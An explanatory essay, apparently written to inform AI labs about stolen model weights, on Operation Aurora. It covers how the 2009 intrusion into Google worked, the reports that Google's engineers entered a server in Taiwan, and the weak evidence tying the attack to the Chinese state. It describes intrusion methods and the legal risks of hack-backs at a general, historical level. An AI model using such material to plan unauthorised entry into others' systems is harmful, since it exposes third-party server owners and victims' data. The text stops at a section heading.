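# Google's response to the 2010 Operation Aurora intrusion, and what it suggests for AI labs that pursue weight thieves abroad

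## The intrusion into Google and the terms needed to discuss it

Operation Aurora was a campaign of computer intrusions in 2009 against Google and at least twenty other companies. The security firm McAfee named it after a word in a file path in the malware. Google detected the intruders in its network in mid-December 2009, and on 12 January 2010 it announced that the attack had come from China. In the same announcement it said it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search results, which makes the reactions to the two statements hard to separate. Between the detection and the announcement, according to press accounts that rest mostly on unnamed sources, Google's engineers also entered a server in Taiwan to find out who the intruders were.

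A trained AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without paying to train it. If a thief abroad stole an AI company's weights, the company would have to decide, as Google did, how far to pursue the thief and what to say publicly about the country the theft came from.

### Google in China before 2010

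Google opened google.cn, a search site for mainland China, in January 2006. It agreed to omit results that the authorities prohibited, and it told users at the foot of the page when it had done so. People in the mainland could already reach google.com, but Chinese filters blocked much of what it linked to. Google believed that wider access to information outweighed its discomfort at censoring some results, as its chief legal officer, David Drummond, later wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010). It also said in 2006 that it would reconsider if the arrangement failed to achieve its aims.

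By 2009 Google held a solid second place in the search market in China, which had about 338 million internet users. Google had about 30 per cent of the market and Baidu, the domestic leader, had 61 per cent, according to figures from the research firm Analysys International in IT Pro's *Timeline*. Other estimates of Google's share for the period range from 29 to 36 per cent.

Relations with officials worsened that year. In March, China blocked YouTube, which Google owns, after footage of Chinese security forces beating Tibetans appeared on the site. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, relayed a complaint that censorship was working as industrial policy. The authorities had blocked Google's and Microsoft's search sites but not Baidu, although Baidu returned similar results, and some users who typed Google's address reportedly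 landed on Baidu. Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's Chinese business since 2005, left in September. Google was therefore already in a dispute with Beijing over censorship when it discovered the intrusion, and Drummond cited both the attack and the past year's restrictions on speech as reasons for reviewing its business in China.

### The course of the intrusion

The attackers got in through Google's staff. In a book chapter excerpted by Literary Hub, the journalist Nicole Perlroth writes that employees in the Beijing office used an external Microsoft messaging service to chat with colleagues, partners and clients, and that several of them clicked a link attached to the same message, "Go Kill Yourself". In an earlier account, which the New York Times published in April 2010 and IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* summarised, only one employee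 clicked. According to a McAfee paper reported in CRN's *RSA*, the links used across the campaign came by e-mail or chat from what looked like a trusted source.

According to Perlroth, the link led to a website in Taiwan. The malicious page contained JavaScript, code that browsers run automatically, and McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* explains what happened next. The script exploited a memory error in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, so the user only had to open the page. The exploit then downloaded and ran a program that installed a remote-access Trojan, which is hidden software that starts with the computer and lets someone elsewhere view, create and change its contents.

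Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because attackers use it before the maker has released a fix. Microsoft confirmed this one on 14 January 2010 (Krebs on Security, 2010) and found it in every version of the browser it still supported. According to SC Magazine, the attacks Microsoft had seen by then hit only Internet Explorer 6, the oldest of those versions. Microsoft later admitted it had known of the flaw since September 2009.

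Once installed, the Trojan contacted its operators over a connection that imitated SSL, the encryption secure websites used, so that the traffic looked like ordinary web browsing. It connected to command-and-control servers, the computers through which intruders direct their malware, in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan. Some ran on stolen customer accounts at Rackspace, a hosting company in Texas. Eli Jellenc of iDefense, the security research arm of the internet company VeriSign, described a slightly different layout in CBS News' *Do Clues Point to Global Hack Conspiracy?*, with control servers in Taiwan and stolen data stored at Rackspace. Rackspace confirmed that one server had been compromised and said it had helped with the investigation.

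The control servers were also hard to track. Alex Stamos, then a partner at the security firm iSEC Partners, was investigating the attack with several victims when he wrote *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (2010). In it, he noted that the intruders favored dynamic DNS, a service that keeps one internet name pointing at an address that can change. This let them move their servers ahead of the investigators.

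Stamos describes how the intruders usually spread from the first infected computer, covering the victims in general rather than Google specifically. They used login credentials stored on that machine to gain wider rights on the company's Windows network, went after the central server that holds everyone's passwords in scrambled form, and cracked the passwords. Then they logged in through the company's own remote-access system, as an employee working from home would. At Google, according to a New York Times source, the intruders went from the employee's computer in China to the machines of a critical group of developers at headquarters in Mountain View, California. From there they gained control of a software repository, where programmers keep source code, the human-readable text of their programs.

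Google managed its code with a commercial product called Perforce. McAfee examined it and found weaknesses, including passwords sent over the network unencrypted. CRN reported that these weaknesses gave the attackers easy access, while CIO reported that they had little to do with the attacks. The disagreement may not matter much, since most companies put little security or logging around their source code anyway, according to George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer. He said that an intruder who got into such a system could alter or add code as well as copy it.

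Google noticed the intrusion in mid-December. According to Perlroth, an intern was watching newly installed alarms, which went off so often that staff usually assumed a harmless cause. This signal kept moving very fast from one employee's computer to the next. Within days Google had called in Mandiant, a Virginia firm that specialises in responding to break-ins, whose investigators traced the intrusion from the infected machines back to the chats in Beijing.

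### What the intruders took

Google said that the attack had resulted in the theft of intellectual property but did not say what kind. It also said that the attackers had mostly failed at a primary goal, which was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. According to Google, they appeared to have reached two accounts, and in those only subject lines and account information such as the creation date. In a second post that day, *Keeping your data safe* (2010), Google told business customers that it believed their data was unaffected.

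In the same announcement, Google reported a separate finding that readers easily confuse with the intrusion. Outsiders had been routinely reading the Gmail of dozens of advocates of human rights in China, who lived in the United States, Europe and China. Google thought the outsiders had tricked these users or infected their computers, and said this access did not involve a breach of its own systems.

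In April 2010, the New York Times reported that the intruders had copied source code for Gaia, the system that lets a user sign in once and reach nearly all Google services. According to the report, they had not taken users' passwords. The worry was that they could study the code for weaknesses that Google had missed. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, and a Google spokesman declined to comment on it to SC Magazine. It fits Google's statement that intellectual property was stolen, but Google did not confirm it. Years later, the press reported that the intruders had also reached a database of surveillance requests.

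### How many other companies

Accounts of Aurora put the number of victims at 20, 33, 34 or more than 100. The counts differ mostly because they come from different sources, and only some include Google.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | Google, 12 January 2010 | Other large companies "similarly targeted" |
| 33 or 34 | iDefense, January 2010 | Companies targeted; 34 with Google included |
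| Over 30 | Stamos, February 2010 | Other companies that Google notified of an infection |
| Over 100 | Stamos, February 2010 | Companies that later investigations suggested as possible targets |

Google gave its figure as a minimum while it was still notifying the other companies, so the iDefense count does not contradict it. The figure of 33 in Krebs on Security is probably the iDefense count without Google. Stamos's number, the largest, deserves the least weight because he cautioned that it was difficult to tell how closely those attackers were related to the ones who broke into Google.

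A company on any of these lists had not necessarily lost anything. Jellenc said that the attack had succeeded in many cases, which implies that it had failed in others. iDefense also withdrew its initial claim that the malicious code arrived in PDF attachments, as iTnews' *iDefense retracts claims made on Adobe's involvement in cyber attacks* reported. McAfee had found no sign of a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader. A month later, Stamos, who was looking at a wider set of victims, still listed both Adobe's software and Internet Explorer as ways in.

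Few victims came forward. Adobe and Rackspace did, and Juniper Networks said it was investigating a similar incident. The Washington Post named Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical.

### Timeline

The start of the campaign is the least certain date. Many accounts put it in mid-2009, and iDefense gave a reason for doing so. In July 2009, somebody sent malicious PDF files to workers at about 100 US technology companies, with code that resembled the December samples. The control servers for the two attacks had internet addresses only six apart. But both addresses belonged to Linode, a company that rents out servers, and iDefense said only that the two attacks might be the same.

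| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | Attackers e-mail malicious PDF files to workers at about 100 US technology companies; the link to Aurora is possible but unproven |
| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects intruders in its network |
| 4 January 2010 | The known command-and-control servers go offline, for reasons never established |
| 12 January 2010 | Google announces the attack and says that it will no longer censor google.cn; US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asks China for an explanation |
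| 14 January 2010 | McAfee describes the browser flaw and names the campaign; Microsoft confirms the flaw |
| 21 January 2010 | Microsoft releases a repair; Clinton gives a speech on internet freedom |
| February 2010 | Press reports trace the attack to two Chinese schools, which deny involvement; researchers say that related attacks are continuing |
| 22 March 2010 | Google begins to redirect google.cn to its uncensored Hong Kong site |
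| 30 March 2010 | Google searches fail across mainland China for about a day |
| 20 April 2010 | The New York Times reports the theft of sign-on code |
| 30 June 2010 | Google replaces the automatic redirect with a link, to protect its Chinese operating licence |
| 9 July 2010 | Google says that China has renewed the licence |

### Terms

A relay server is a computer that intruders send traffic or stolen files through to hide their location. Its owner is often an innocent third party. A company that traced its missing files to the Rackspace machine, for example, would have found a hosting firm in Texas but not yet learned anything about the thief. A transit state is a country where a relay server is located, and it may have no part in the attack. Taiwan was a transit state in Aurora.

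Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. The term covers three different findings: the machine used, the people who used it, and the state or organisation behind them. A factory that traces a break-in to a computer in a university library has identified the machine. Camera footage might identify the student at the keyboard, but it would not show whether a ministry was paying the student. As soon as Google's news broke, John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research group that advises the US government, told reporters that investigators can trace an attack to a country, but that proving a government agency did it is very difficult.

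A counter-investigation is a victim's own effort to identify its attackers. Much of it can happen on the victim's premises, where staff read their own logs and analyse the malware. It becomes a hack-back when the victim enters, without authorisation, a computer that its attacker has been using. For example, an accounting firm hacks back if it finds its clients' files on a stranger's server, guesses the password and deletes them. If the firm only opens the folder and copies the login records, without changing anything, its access is read-only. This does less harm, but it is still a hack-back because nobody gave the firm permission to enter the server. The press accounts of Google and the Taiwan server describe engineers looking around inside it and do not mention any deletion or damage.

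## How Google traced the intruders to a server in Taiwan and reportedly entered it

### The trail out of Google's network

Google's engineers reached the Taiwan server by following the data leaving their network. Accounts of how the hunt began differ. In Perlroth's version, an intern was watching alarms. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), a summary of a film series that Google released that year, dates the discovery to 14 December 2009, when the security manager Heather Adkins and her colleagues noticed a suspicious message to an employee. The two versions are compatible, since an alarm could have led staff to the message. The Washington Times (2010) instead reported that a Chinese human rights activist in New York told Google that somebody in Taiwan was also using his e-mail account. The newspaper probably confused the intrusion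 with the separate hijacking of activists' Gmail accounts.

Android Authority reported that the investigation quickly grew from one conference room to the whole building, and that Google's security experts came to Mountain View from around the world and examined hard drives pulled from across the campus. According to an unnamed source in Computerworld's *Google attack part of widespread spying effort* (2010), staff realised shortly before Christmas that the malware was reaching a system Google used to answer search warrants. On Christmas Eve, Google's co-founder Larry Page led a meeting about the intrusion.

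Google did not publish its tracing method, but Stamos's advice to other companies describes how such a search usually works. He found the most useful evidence in DNS queries, which turn an internet name into a numerical address. An infected computer keeps looking up the name of its control server. Once staff notice the name, they can search their logs for every other computer that has looked it up, then check records of outgoing traffic to see where those computers sent data.

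Harris (2014) writes in *Google's secret NSA alliance*, an excerpt from his book *@War*, that Google's engineers traced the intrusion to a server in Taiwan that received the data after it left Google's systems. He writes that they wanted concrete evidence to give to US law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Dissent (2010), in *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*, quotes the journalist Kim Zetter as saying that the stolen data went to internet addresses in Taiwan.

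Google could use its own logs to see files leaving for an address in Taiwan. To learn who picked them up there and which other companies the intruders were stealing from, somebody had to look at the server.

### What the engineers reportedly saw, and whom they told

*After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010), by David Sanger and John Markoff of The New York Times, is the fullest early account of the next step. They reported that Google gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it believed was the source of the attacks. On that computer, its engineers saw evidence of the aftermath of attacks on Google and at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. Sanger and Markoff did not say what this evidence was. It could have been stolen files, a list of infected computers, or records of connections from the companies' networks.

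Accounts disagree about what the server did, which would have determined what there was to find on it. Harris wrote that it received stolen data. Computerworld said it controlled the hacked systems. According to The Washington Times, the links in the attackers' messages led to a "pirated" server in Taiwan, which installed the Trojan on the victim's computer. Jellenc of iDefense placed the control servers in Taiwan but the stolen data in Texas. One machine can do all of these jobs, but there may have been several, since the Times elsewhere refers to "servers" in Taiwan. A server that only delivered the malware might have held little more than a record of who had clicked, so the reported findings better fit a control server or a store of stolen data.

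Several sources gave the figure of 33 companies, but they may all have got it from the same place. Computerworld reported that iDefense was helping some of the victims "that Google had uncovered", so iDefense may have started its count from Google's list.

According to The New York Times, Google alerted US intelligence and law enforcement officials and worked with them to assemble evidence that the organisers were in mainland China. Harris names the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and says Google also shared its findings with the other targeted companies. Stamos also wrote that Google notified more than 30 companies. Adobe learned of its intrusion on 2 January, though it did not say from whom.

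These warnings are good indirect evidence that Google had seen data outside its own network, because a company's own logs do not normally show who else an intruder is stealing from. But the list of victims may not have come from the server in Taiwan, since the compromised Rackspace server could have held similar records.

The date of the entry is uncertain too. The Times reported that Google began its "secret counteroffensive" in December, and the known control servers went offline on 4 January. If the Taiwan machine was one of them, Google had about three weeks to enter it.

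### Who reported the entry

On 13 January, the day after Google's announcement, Computerworld reported that Google's security team had "eventually managed to gain access" to a control server and had discovered the other victims that way. It cited "several sources familiar with the situation", but it is unclear from the wording whether they vouched for the access or only for the number of companies.

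There is some reason to trust Computerworld's reporting, because another of its claims, about the search-warrant system, later held up. In *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google*, Schneier (2010) conceded that nobody had confirmed that story, on which he had based an essay. Three years later, *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) reported former government officials as saying that the attackers had reached a database connected with US surveillance requests, which is close to what Computerworld's source had described. However, that source was a single anonymous person, who may not have been among those who spoke about the server.

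The Times account, published on 14 January, cites no source for its statement that Google gained access to the computer. It attributes the next sentence, on what the engineers saw inside, to "a government consultant who has spoken with the investigators", so the consultant's information was secondhand.

The closest thing to a confirmation from inside Google comes later in the same article, where Google engineers disclosed new details of their investigation in interviews with Sanger and Markoff. The engineers conceded that even their "counterintelligence operation, taking over the Taiwan server" could not prove who was behind the attack. The quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase, so we can't tell from them which words the engineers used or how much control "taking over" involved. But it is hard to see how the engineers could have discussed the limits of the operation if it had never happened.

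Later retellings sounded more certain but added no evidence. NDTV's *The unproved charge in Google's China stance* (2010) ran a nearly identical text the next day, which kept the description of what the engineers saw but left out the consultant. Gizmodo's *Google Hacked the Chinese Hackers Right Back* changed "gain access" to "breaking into". A reader who counted these as separate reports would overestimate how many people had vouched for the break-in.

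The most direct statement came in 2014, when a former senior intelligence official familiar with Google's response told Harris, "Google broke in to the server." The official also said that the decision carried some legal risk, which would be an odd thing to say if the server's owner had invited Google in. Harris was more cautious about the method and wrote that it was still unclear how the investigators gained access. He also wrote that Google did not destroy what it found.

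Harris's official is a new source but may have learned of the entry from what Google told the government, and Harris does not claim that the official took part in it. In all the accounts, Google got into the machine, but only one unnamed person explicitly says that it broke in.

### What Google has said

In its announcement of 12 January 2010, Google said it had discovered the other victims "as part of our investigation" but did not mention a server. In March, when the Washington Times asked about the attack, Google declined to give details.

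One Google employee did discuss the story in public. That January, Gadi Evron, a security commentator, asked on a network operators' mailing list whether Google had hacked a Taiwanese server. If so, he wrote, "good for them", but it was still illegal and he wanted details. In a blog post, he had said that Google might have worked through the Taiwanese authorities, or that somebody else might have entered the server on its behalf. Menscher (2010), a security engineer at Google, replied that Evron was treating incomplete information from "people tangential to an investigation" as fact. He also objected that Evron would assume Google had broken the law unless it disclosed details of an ongoing criminal investigation.

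Menscher neither confirmed nor denied the entry. His complaint fairly describes the consultant in the Times, who had only an indirect connection to the investigation, but not the Google engineers the Times also interviewed. He did not claim in his message to have worked on the case or to speak for the company.

In 2022, Google released a six-part film series whose first episode is about Aurora. The accompanying post, *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, promised "never-before-told stories" but does not mention Taiwan or any server outside Google. Android Authority, which watched the whole series, described the examination of the hard drives and the final clean-up, in which Google cut every employee off from the network and reset all the passwords, but it did not mention the server either. Its summary is an imperfect guide to the film, since it also calls Operation Aurora a project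 that Google started. Still, entering the attackers' server would have been one of the most dramatic parts of the story, and a reviewer listing the "craziest" moments would probably have included it if it were in the film.

Google's silence is weak evidence about whether it broke into the server. A company that had broken into a foreign computer would have legal reasons to keep quiet, but a company that had received help from a hosting company or a foreign police force might have promised to keep that help confidential.

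### How Google could have got in

The day after the announcement, the analyst Richard Stiennon said in Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* that it was unclear how Google had got into the control server. Google could have done so in several ways, only some of which would count as hacking back.

The server's owner may have agreed to let Google in. The Washington Times's use of the word "pirated" suggests that the intruders had taken over someone else's machine, and a business that learns thieves are using its server has good reason to let an investigator look. If the owner did agree, Google would have entered no computer without permission, and the episode would be a precedent for asking the owner's help.

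The hosting company may have helped instead. Google would naturally have turned to the host if the intruders had rented the server, because there would have been no innocent user to ask. Rackspace's cooperation in Texas shows that a host could be willing. The host might have copied the server's contents and given them to Google, whose engineers could then have examined them without connecting to the server. The legality of this would depend on the host's contract with the customer and on local law.

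Evron raised the possibility that the Taiwanese authorities were involved. Police could have seized or copied the server and shared what they found, in which case Taiwan's government would have known about the operation and consented to it. In the Times account, Google alerted American officials after it had seen how many companies were affected, so it would have had to approach the Taiwanese police before its own government. That is possible, but it makes this explanation somewhat less likely, and the Times does not mention any Taiwanese involvement.

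The remaining possibility is that Google, or somebody acting for it, entered without permission. It could have done so without defeating any technical protection. SANS's *The rights and wrongs of the Google hack*, an op-ed by a member of the incident response team at the defence company Lockheed Martin, seems to suggest that Google used the intruders' own login credentials, since intruders often reuse them. The writer admitted that he did not have all the details. Logging in with somebody else's password would still be a hack-back, whether or not it was illegal.

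The Lockheed Martin responder thought Google had decided wrongly, partly because such an entry can reveal to the intruders how much the victim knows. Intruders who notice it can then change the tools and passwords that other companies were using to detect them. He also hoped that Google's staff had not downloaded files stolen from other companies, especially source code. Read-only access does not remove that problem, because copying the evidence may also mean copying a competitor's property. If the hosting company quietly copied the server instead, the intruders would be less likely to notice, but the copy could contain the same files.

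Of these routes, entry without permission fits the reports best. "Secret counteroffensive", "taking over" and "broke in" would be strange ways to describe access that the server's owner had allowed, and the official's remark about legal risk also suggests that Google lacked permission. But two of those three phrases were chosen by journalists, who can make a search with the owner's consent sound like a break-in. Mandiant, the firm that Google called in, has been involved in a dispute about this.

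### Mandiant's arrangement with server owners

Some time after Aurora, Mandiant got access to relay servers by asking their owners. Visi Stark, who joined the firm after early 2011, described the arrangement to Zetter in *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*. Chinese military hackers almost never connected to a victim directly from China. They went through the hacked servers of small, unrelated companies, sometimes using the same one for years. Mandiant would tell a server's owner what was happening and offer to build a replacement if the owner left the old machine running and let Mandiant install monitoring on it. The FBI and the US Air Force's investigators did the same.

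Stark's team called this the "hops program", and it revealed far more than a single look inside a server could. They watched terabytes of stolen files pass through. They often had the commands the hackers had used to pack the files, which included the passwords, so they could open the files and see what had been taken. In 2013 Mandiant published a report that tied the hackers, whom it called APT1, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and identified three of them.

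Even with the owner's permission, Mandiant might be liable for leaving a monitored server running if the hackers used it to attack another company. Stark says the firm kept the programme a closely guarded secret. The lawyers accepted reading what passed through a consenting owner's machine, but not reaching into the hackers' own computers. When Stark's team wanted to slip booby-trapped documents into the stolen files on their way back to the hackers, the lawyers refused because they did not think it was defensible.

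Sanger, who had co-written the Times account of the Taiwan server, claimed in his 2018 book *The Perfect Weapon* that Mandiant's investigators had switched on the cameras in the hackers' laptops and watched them at their desks. According to Federal Times' *Controversial hack back debate undecided after new details* (2018), he had sat with the investigators, and he described hackers in leather jackets who checked sports scores. Hackett (2018), in *Cyber Saturday*, found the claim credible because Sanger said he had been in the room.

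FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, denied it within a week of the book's release. "We did not do this, nor have we ever done this," the company said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. It acknowledged showing Sanger some of its methods but said he had misunderstood them. PCrisk's *FireEye in "Hacking Back" Conundrum* summarizes the statement as saying that he had seen recordings rather than live hacking. FireEye described them as videos of "consensual security monitoring", Federal Times reported. Bejtlich (2018), Mandiant's former chief security officer, also denied that the firm had hacked back for the APT1 report.

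Stark's account makes FireEye's explanation partly plausible. He said the hackers also used the relay servers for private browsing, to get around China's internet filters. Someone monitoring a relay with its owner's consent could therefore have seen them checking sports scores. It is harder to see how such monitoring would have shown their leather jackets, and the public statements do not resolve the contradiction.

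The dispute is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the Taiwan story. If FireEye is right, an experienced reporter saw videos of consensual monitoring and mistook them for a live break-in. A similar misunderstanding could have arisen in 2010, although the Times could then check with Google's engineers. But FireEye rejected Sanger's claim outright, while Google's one known reply, from Menscher, objected to the sourcing and did not dispute the claim itself.

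### What is established, reported and unknown

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009 and found at least 20 other targeted companies | Established | Google's own announcement |
| The intruders used at least one server in Taiwan | Well supported | Several investigators and reporters, who disagree about what it did |
| Google gained access to a server in Taiwan | Reported and probably true | Computerworld, The New York Times (including its interviews with engineers) and Harris; Google has not officially confirmed it |
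| The engineers saw signs there of attacks on at least 33 other companies | Reported | A consultant who had spoken with the investigators, and unnamed sources in Computerworld |
| Google entered without permission | Reported on thin evidence | One unnamed former official in Harris; the wording in The New York Times is consistent with it |
| Google did not destroy anything on the server | Reported | Harris alone |
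| How Google got in, and whether somebody else did it on Google's behalf | Unknown | Only guesses, such as the one in SANS |
| Who owned the server, whether Taiwan's authorities knew, and whether Google copied other companies' files | Unknown | No public account |

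## What the evidence proved about who was behind the attack

The evidence that the intruders worked from mainland China is fairly good, although Google never published the evidence it held. Nobody has publicly proved which individuals carried out the attack. The claim that the Chinese government directed it is plausible, but depends mostly on what the intruders were looking for and on what unnamed people told reporters and diplomats.

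### From Taiwan to the mainland

Google's staff soon decided that the attack had come from mainland China and only passed through Taiwan. A Google executive told The New York Times that it "only took a few seconds" to see this, but did not explain how. The Taiwan server's connection logs are a likely source, since they may have recorded the address the intruders connected from. Google then worked with US officials on the evidence for a mainland origin, which the Times called "powerful" but did not describe.

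An IP address in China would not have proved who was behind the attack. Someone in another country could have broken into a computer in Shanghai and connected to Taiwan through it, just as the intruders went through Taiwan to reach California.

Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security firm SecureWorks, looked for clues in the Aurora Trojan, which antivirus companies called Hydraq. His post, now on the security firm Sophos's website as *Operation Aurora*, discusses the Trojan's cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from data to detect errors. Programmers usually speed up this calculation with a stored table of 256 constants, but Hydraq used a table of only 16.

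Stewart searched the web for source code built the same way and found one full match, which gave the same output for the same input. It came from a Chinese-language paper on saving memory in microcontrollers, and almost every page he could find about the method was in Chinese. On Windows, the routine produced a result of the wrong length, so it matched no standard version of the check. This suggests the programmer copied the code without adapting it.

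Stewart reasonably concluded that the malware's author could comfortably read simplified Chinese. His evidence that the author was in the People's Republic was weaker, because many people who read simplified Chinese live elsewhere. A web search also cannot show who had used the same routine in printed manuals or unpublished programs. And whoever wrote the malware may not have been the person who used it against Google.

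Stewart was careful about the rest of the evidence. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into a working program, often leave a language code in the file. Hydraq's language code was English, so its author had either worked on an English-language system or changed the language code afterwards. Stewart wrote that, apart from the use of control servers with Chinese addresses, there was no "hard evidence" that the Chinese state or its agents were involved. Other investigators placed the control servers in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan, though they may have been looking at different samples. The security firm HBGary also found that the code was Chinese-language but could not tie it to any government body.

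### The consultant and the two schools

In February 2010, the press reported several leads on individuals. The Financial Times wrote that US analysts had identified the author of the part of the program that exploited the browser flaw. *Chinese consultant wrote code used in Google attack* (2010) described him as a Chinese freelance security consultant in his thirties with government ties. InternetNews' *U.S. May Know Source of Google Cyber Attack* added that he had posted pieces of the program on a hacking forum and called it something he was "working on". He had not launched the attack, but Chinese officials had "special access" to his work.

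All of this came from one unnamed researcher who worked for the US government. If true, it identifies someone who wrote a program, and anyone who read the forum might have copied some of his code. "Special access" could mean that officials commissioned the program or only that they saw it early.

The New York Times reported that investigators had traced the attacks to computers at Shanghai Jiaotong University and the Lanxiang Vocational School in Shandong province. Some of the evidence came from a US military contractor that had faced the same attack (Prince, *Google Attacks Linked to 2 Chinese Schools*, 2010). The investigators also suspected a link to a computer science class that a Ukrainian professor taught at Lanxiang, according to Reuters' *Probe Traces Google Hack to Chinese Schools* (2010).

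Both schools denied involvement. Reuters' *Chinese schools deny link to Google attack* (2010) reported that a Jiaotong spokesperson called the allegations baseless and said that even if the university's computers appeared to be involved, the hackers might not have been there. According to Gizmodo's *Chinese students behind Google hacks*, a Lanxiang spokesperson told the Guardian that the school taught middle-school graduates to use programs such as Photoshop, and that anyone able to hack Google would have no reason to study there. Tech Wire Asia's *Schools in China say they weren't behind hacking* reported that Li Zixiang, a Communist Party official at Lanxiang, said the students were on their winter break. They were on break in February, but that has little bearing on what happened the previous December.

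Staff at the schools said more than the spokespeople did. A Jiaotong professor told the Times that it was "quite normal" for students to hack into foreign networks, but added that outsiders often hijacked the university's IP addresses. Lanxiang's dean of computer science said that his students could not have carried out such an attack, but acknowledged that the military often recruited them. *The Dragon and the Computer* (Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef, 2013) counts these answers among the signs of Chinese government involvement. They are weak signs, because a school can have students who hack and graduates who join the military without having any part in the attack on Google.

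The attack probably did pass through the schools, since investigators inventing a culprit would be unlikely to choose a vocational college. But a university network with thousands of poorly protected computers is a convenient relay. The intruders might have worked from Jiaotong's computers, or they might only have routed traffic through them, as they did with the server in Taiwan.

The Wall Street Journal reported another possible culprit, a prominent Asian hacking group that was probably Chinese. These leads could all be correct, since a consultant could have written the exploit and the group could have used it from hijacked school computers, but no public evidence connects them.

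### The case for state direction

iDefense made the most direct early claim. The addresses from which the attack came and the "drop server", where the intruders left stolen data, belonged in its view to one foreign entity made up of "agents of the Chinese state or proxies thereof". Shakarian and colleagues quote this sentence, which does not explain how iDefense got from the addresses to the state. iDefense's own Eli Jellenc had said that the stolen data was at Rackspace in Texas, on what turned out to be a compromised machine. iDefense must therefore have meant that the entity was using the server. To know that, it would have needed evidence about the user as well as the address. "Proxies" is also a broad word that could cover an army contractor or a student whom officials merely tolerated.

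Shakarian and colleagues also say that Aurora resembled the July 2009 attacks that flooded websites in South Korea and Washington with traffic. They attribute this comparison to iDefense, but other accounts of iDefense's findings describe malicious PDF files sent in July 2009 to workers at US technology companies. Shakarian and colleagues may have confused two sets of attacks, so the comparison adds little evidence about who was behind Aurora.

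Symantec, the antivirus company, followed the attackers' tools for the next three years. In September 2012, O'Gorman and McDonald, in *The Elderwood Project*, linked Aurora to later attacks on defence suppliers, human rights groups and others. The group had used eight zero-days in under three years, while Symantec counted only about eight serious ones from all attackers in 2011. O'Gorman and McDonald argued that only a large criminal organisation, a state or attackers with a state's support could have sorted through so much stolen information. They did not choose between these, and Dark Reading's *Google Aurora Attackers Still On Loose, Symantec Says* noted that they did not mention China as the origin.

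The link between the 2012 attacks and Aurora was also open to challenge. Hydraq, the Trojan used in Aurora, and two later Trojans had been disguised with the same packer, a tool that conceals a program's code. Researchers at RSA, another security company, had tracked the 2012 attacks independently. They told SecurityWeek that they disagreed with Symantec about the link because the packer was easy to find online, so two unrelated groups could have used it. RSA's Alex Cox acknowledged that Symantec might have seen evidence it had not published. He also thought China's role in the later attacks was unproven, because Chinese text in the malware showed only that its developer could read the language.

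Even if the tools did come from one place, the same people may not have used them every time. *Elderwood Platform is still providing Zero-Day exploits* (Paganini, 2014) reports that by 2014 Symantec believed a group supplying zero-day exploits was behind the Elderwood tools, and such a supplier may have several customers. The research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups. Its entry *Elderwood* (2018), last revised in November 2024, still calls Elderwood a "suspected" Chinese group that was "reportedly" responsible for the Google intrusion.

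The US government may know more. A unit of the People's Liberation Army reportedly directed the attack, but that conclusion is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. In *Cyber Command was worried that WikiLeaks dump would burn Operation Aurora intel*, Vavra (2020) reported that a declassified report by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation, suggests that the Pentagon knew who was behind Aurora. Cyber Command feared that leaked diplomatic cables would reveal which malware, internet addresses and domains the government was tracking. But the released copy of the report is heavily redacted and names neither Aurora nor any Chinese group. It is evidence that American agencies were closely following some set of hackers, but only weak evidence about who attacked Google.

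### The embassy cable

The leaked cable most often cited as proof of high-level direction came from the US embassy in Beijing in January 2010. *US embassy cables* (2010) attributes the claim to a "well-placed contact", who said the State Council Information Office, a government body involved in internet censorship, had coordinated the intrusions. According to the contact, the direction came at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The diplomats noted that it was unclear whether President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao had known of the operation before Google's announcement.

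*Cables Discuss Vast Hacking by a China That Fears the Web* (Glanz and Markoff, 2010) names the leaders as Li Changchun, the senior propaganda official, and Zhou Yongkang, the top security official. According to an earlier cable, Li had searched for his own name on google.com, found critical results, and then ordered three state telecommunications companies to stop doing business with Google, so he already had a grievance against the company.

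The New York Times found the embassy's contact, who gave a different account. He said that the director of the Propaganda Department had coordinated a campaign to put pressure on Google, and that Li and Zhou had approved some of its steps. But he had no direct knowledge connecting either man to the hacking, which he considered a matter for security officials. In another version of the article, NDTV's *Cables discuss vast hacking by a China that fears the web*, the contact said he had never made the claim in the cable and doubted that Li had directed the attack.

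The diplomats may have misunderstood him and conflated the pressure campaign with the intrusion. He may also have taken back what he told them because WikiLeaks had just made it public and he had good reason to be afraid. Either way, the claim came from one person who did not stand by it. AP's headline, *Chinese leaders ordered hacking on Google, US diplomatic cable shows* (2010), made a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

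The cable is better evidence that Chinese leaders were hostile to Google than that they ordered the intrusion. The contact said the operations were "one hundred percent" political and had nothing to do with helping Google's Chinese competitors. That conflicts with O'Gorman and McDonald's description of a group devoted to the wholesale theft of intellectual property, and with another contact in the same cable, who said he believed a member of the Standing Committee was working with Baidu against Google.

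Glanz and Markoff wrote that many of the intrusions described in other cables seemed to depend on freelancers and "patriotic hackers". Civilian or military authorities supported these people but did not control them from day to day. If Aurora worked this way, Beijing may not have ordered it, and the state's role would be hard to establish.

### Why taking over the server did not settle the question

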